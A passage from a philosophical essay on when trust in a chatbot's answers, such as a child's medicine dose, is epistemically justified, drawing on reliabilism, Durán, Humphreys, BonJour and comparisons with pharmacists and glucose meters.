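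The first kind alone is not enough. For example, one program sorted 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 percent accuracy. When its developers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had evidently found some pattern in the original photos. Durán still denies that the score justified believing that a person was a criminal. No sound theory of crime supported the inference from faces, and developers can raise a score through their choice of data and settings. A high score on medical exams would likewise be only one sign of the reliability of the mother's chatbot, along with pharmacists' checks of its doses and a public record of its errors.

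The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection to relying on success rates. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) explains it with a face recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect. Wrongly placing one innocent person at a crime scene hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks such an error can be reason enough to stop calling it reliable.

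Durán proposes several conditions under which people can keep or restore their trust in a program. If circumstances change, as when people began to wear masks during the pandemic, they should suspend their trust until the original conditions return or someone adapts the program. This is much like giving the program a range of validity. He also suggests running the program again under similar conditions to separate bad luck from a systematic fault. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic.

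The second test is unsafe for a language model. Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose in 10 percent of runs. After one such answer, a second run has a 90 percent chance of being correct, so a tester will usually mistake the error for bad luck. Yet one in ten parents will be told to give the overdose. The tester has to measure how often the error occurs, which takes many runs.

Humphreys's objection applies to a plain ratio of true to false answers. Two chatbots can each be right 98 percent of the time, but when they are wrong, one is off by 5 milligrams and the other by a factor of ten. An error profile that reports serious failures separately, as Zhao's does, distinguishes them. It does not settle how many serious failures are acceptable. Nor can 119 tests without a failure rule out a rate of one serious failure in 10,000 conversations.

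### Pharmacists have no package insert

The mother could ask a pharmacist instead. Pharmacists don't publish their error rates by language, wording and time of day, and their answers can also vary with how a question is worded. If she is justified in believing the pharmacist, the lack of a specification cannot by itself make her belief in the chatbot unjustified. This is a good reply to anyone who would hold language models to the standard of instruments, but a pharmacist offers other things that partly serve the purpose of a specification.

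One reason to trust a pharmacist's answer is a track record. The pharmacist has passed exams and answered such questions for years, and someone who knows the dose for a child of 12 kilograms can normally work it out for one of 14. The pharmacist is also the same person from one week to the next, so the record still applies. A model's success on one question is a less reliable guide to its success on a similar one, and an alias can refer to a different model tomorrow. A dated snapshot can build up a track record if someone collects the results.

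Professionals also work within boundaries. A pharmacist's licence covers certain tasks, and a good pharmacist sends a child with alarming symptoms to a doctor. General chatbots have often answered whatever people asked, but developers can build in boundaries, as UpDoc did with its insulin app.

Accountability also matters. A pharmacist who gives a dangerous dose may lose their licence or have to pay damages. That risk gives pharmacists a reason to take care, and an investigation can alert colleagues to the error. A model has no licence to lose, but courts and regulators can hold its provider responsible. Accountability makes answers more reliable only if someone then finds and corrects the cause of the error. It may matter more for a model than for a person, because a fault in a popular model can reach millions of users at once.

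None of these substitutes gives an error rate, and an experienced expert can be confidently wrong. Courts ask for more where a mistake could send someone to prison. Durán describes an American rule of evidence as requiring known error rates for expert witnesses' methods, though in practice judges weigh the error rate along with other factors. The comparison with experts therefore supports trusting a model without a full specification if it has a comparable record, limits and oversight, but not if it only gives fluent answers.

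### Must the user know the range?

A patient with a normal haematocrit can get an accurate reading from a glucose meter without knowing what haematocrit is. On the simplest form of reliabilism, the patient's belief in the reading is justified because the meter is reliable under the actual conditions, whether or not the patient knows what they are.

Beddor discusses a well-known objection by Laurence BonJour. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has the power. He has a hunch that the president is in New York, and believes it. BonJour considers this belief irrational even though a reliable process produced it. Goldman replies that Norman does have evidence that he lacks the power, because if he were clairvoyant he would probably have noticed by now. Beddor tests this reply with a clairvoyant baby, who has had no chance to gather such evidence, and is inclined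 to call the baby's belief justified.

Most chatbot users are more like the adult Norman. They have heard that chatbots invent things and may have seen it happen. Such evidence can *defeat* a belief's justification by removing support the belief would otherwise have. In another of Beddor's examples, a visitor sees a red sculpture, and a museum employee tells her that it is white and lit by a red light. She is no longer justified in believing that it is red, even if the employee is mistaken.

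So if the mother has read that chatbots often get children's doses wrong, it is not enough that her question falls within the range where this chatbot is reliable. She also needs some reason to think the chatbot is dependable for this kind of question, such as a published test or a matching figure on the medicine's leaflet, though she does not need to know the exact failure rate. If she learns that the provider replaced the model yesterday, the old test results give her much less support until someone repeats the tests, even if the new version is just as good.

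If the model is updated without notice and the new version is unreliable about doses, her next belief is unjustified on the reliabilist view, even though she has no way of knowing this and has done nothing wrong.

A user with no evidence against the chatbot can be justified in believing its answers just by using it within its reliable range. She still needs to know something about that range to decide when to stop relying on it. After a good answer about paracetamol, she might ask about an epilepsy drug on which the chatbot is right only 70 percent of the time, and the reply may contain no warning. Someone else can know the limits and warn her, as Roche does by having its meter display an error message in the cold. The chatbot's maker could add a similar warning for epilepsy drugs, but only after measuring how often the chatbot gets them wrong.
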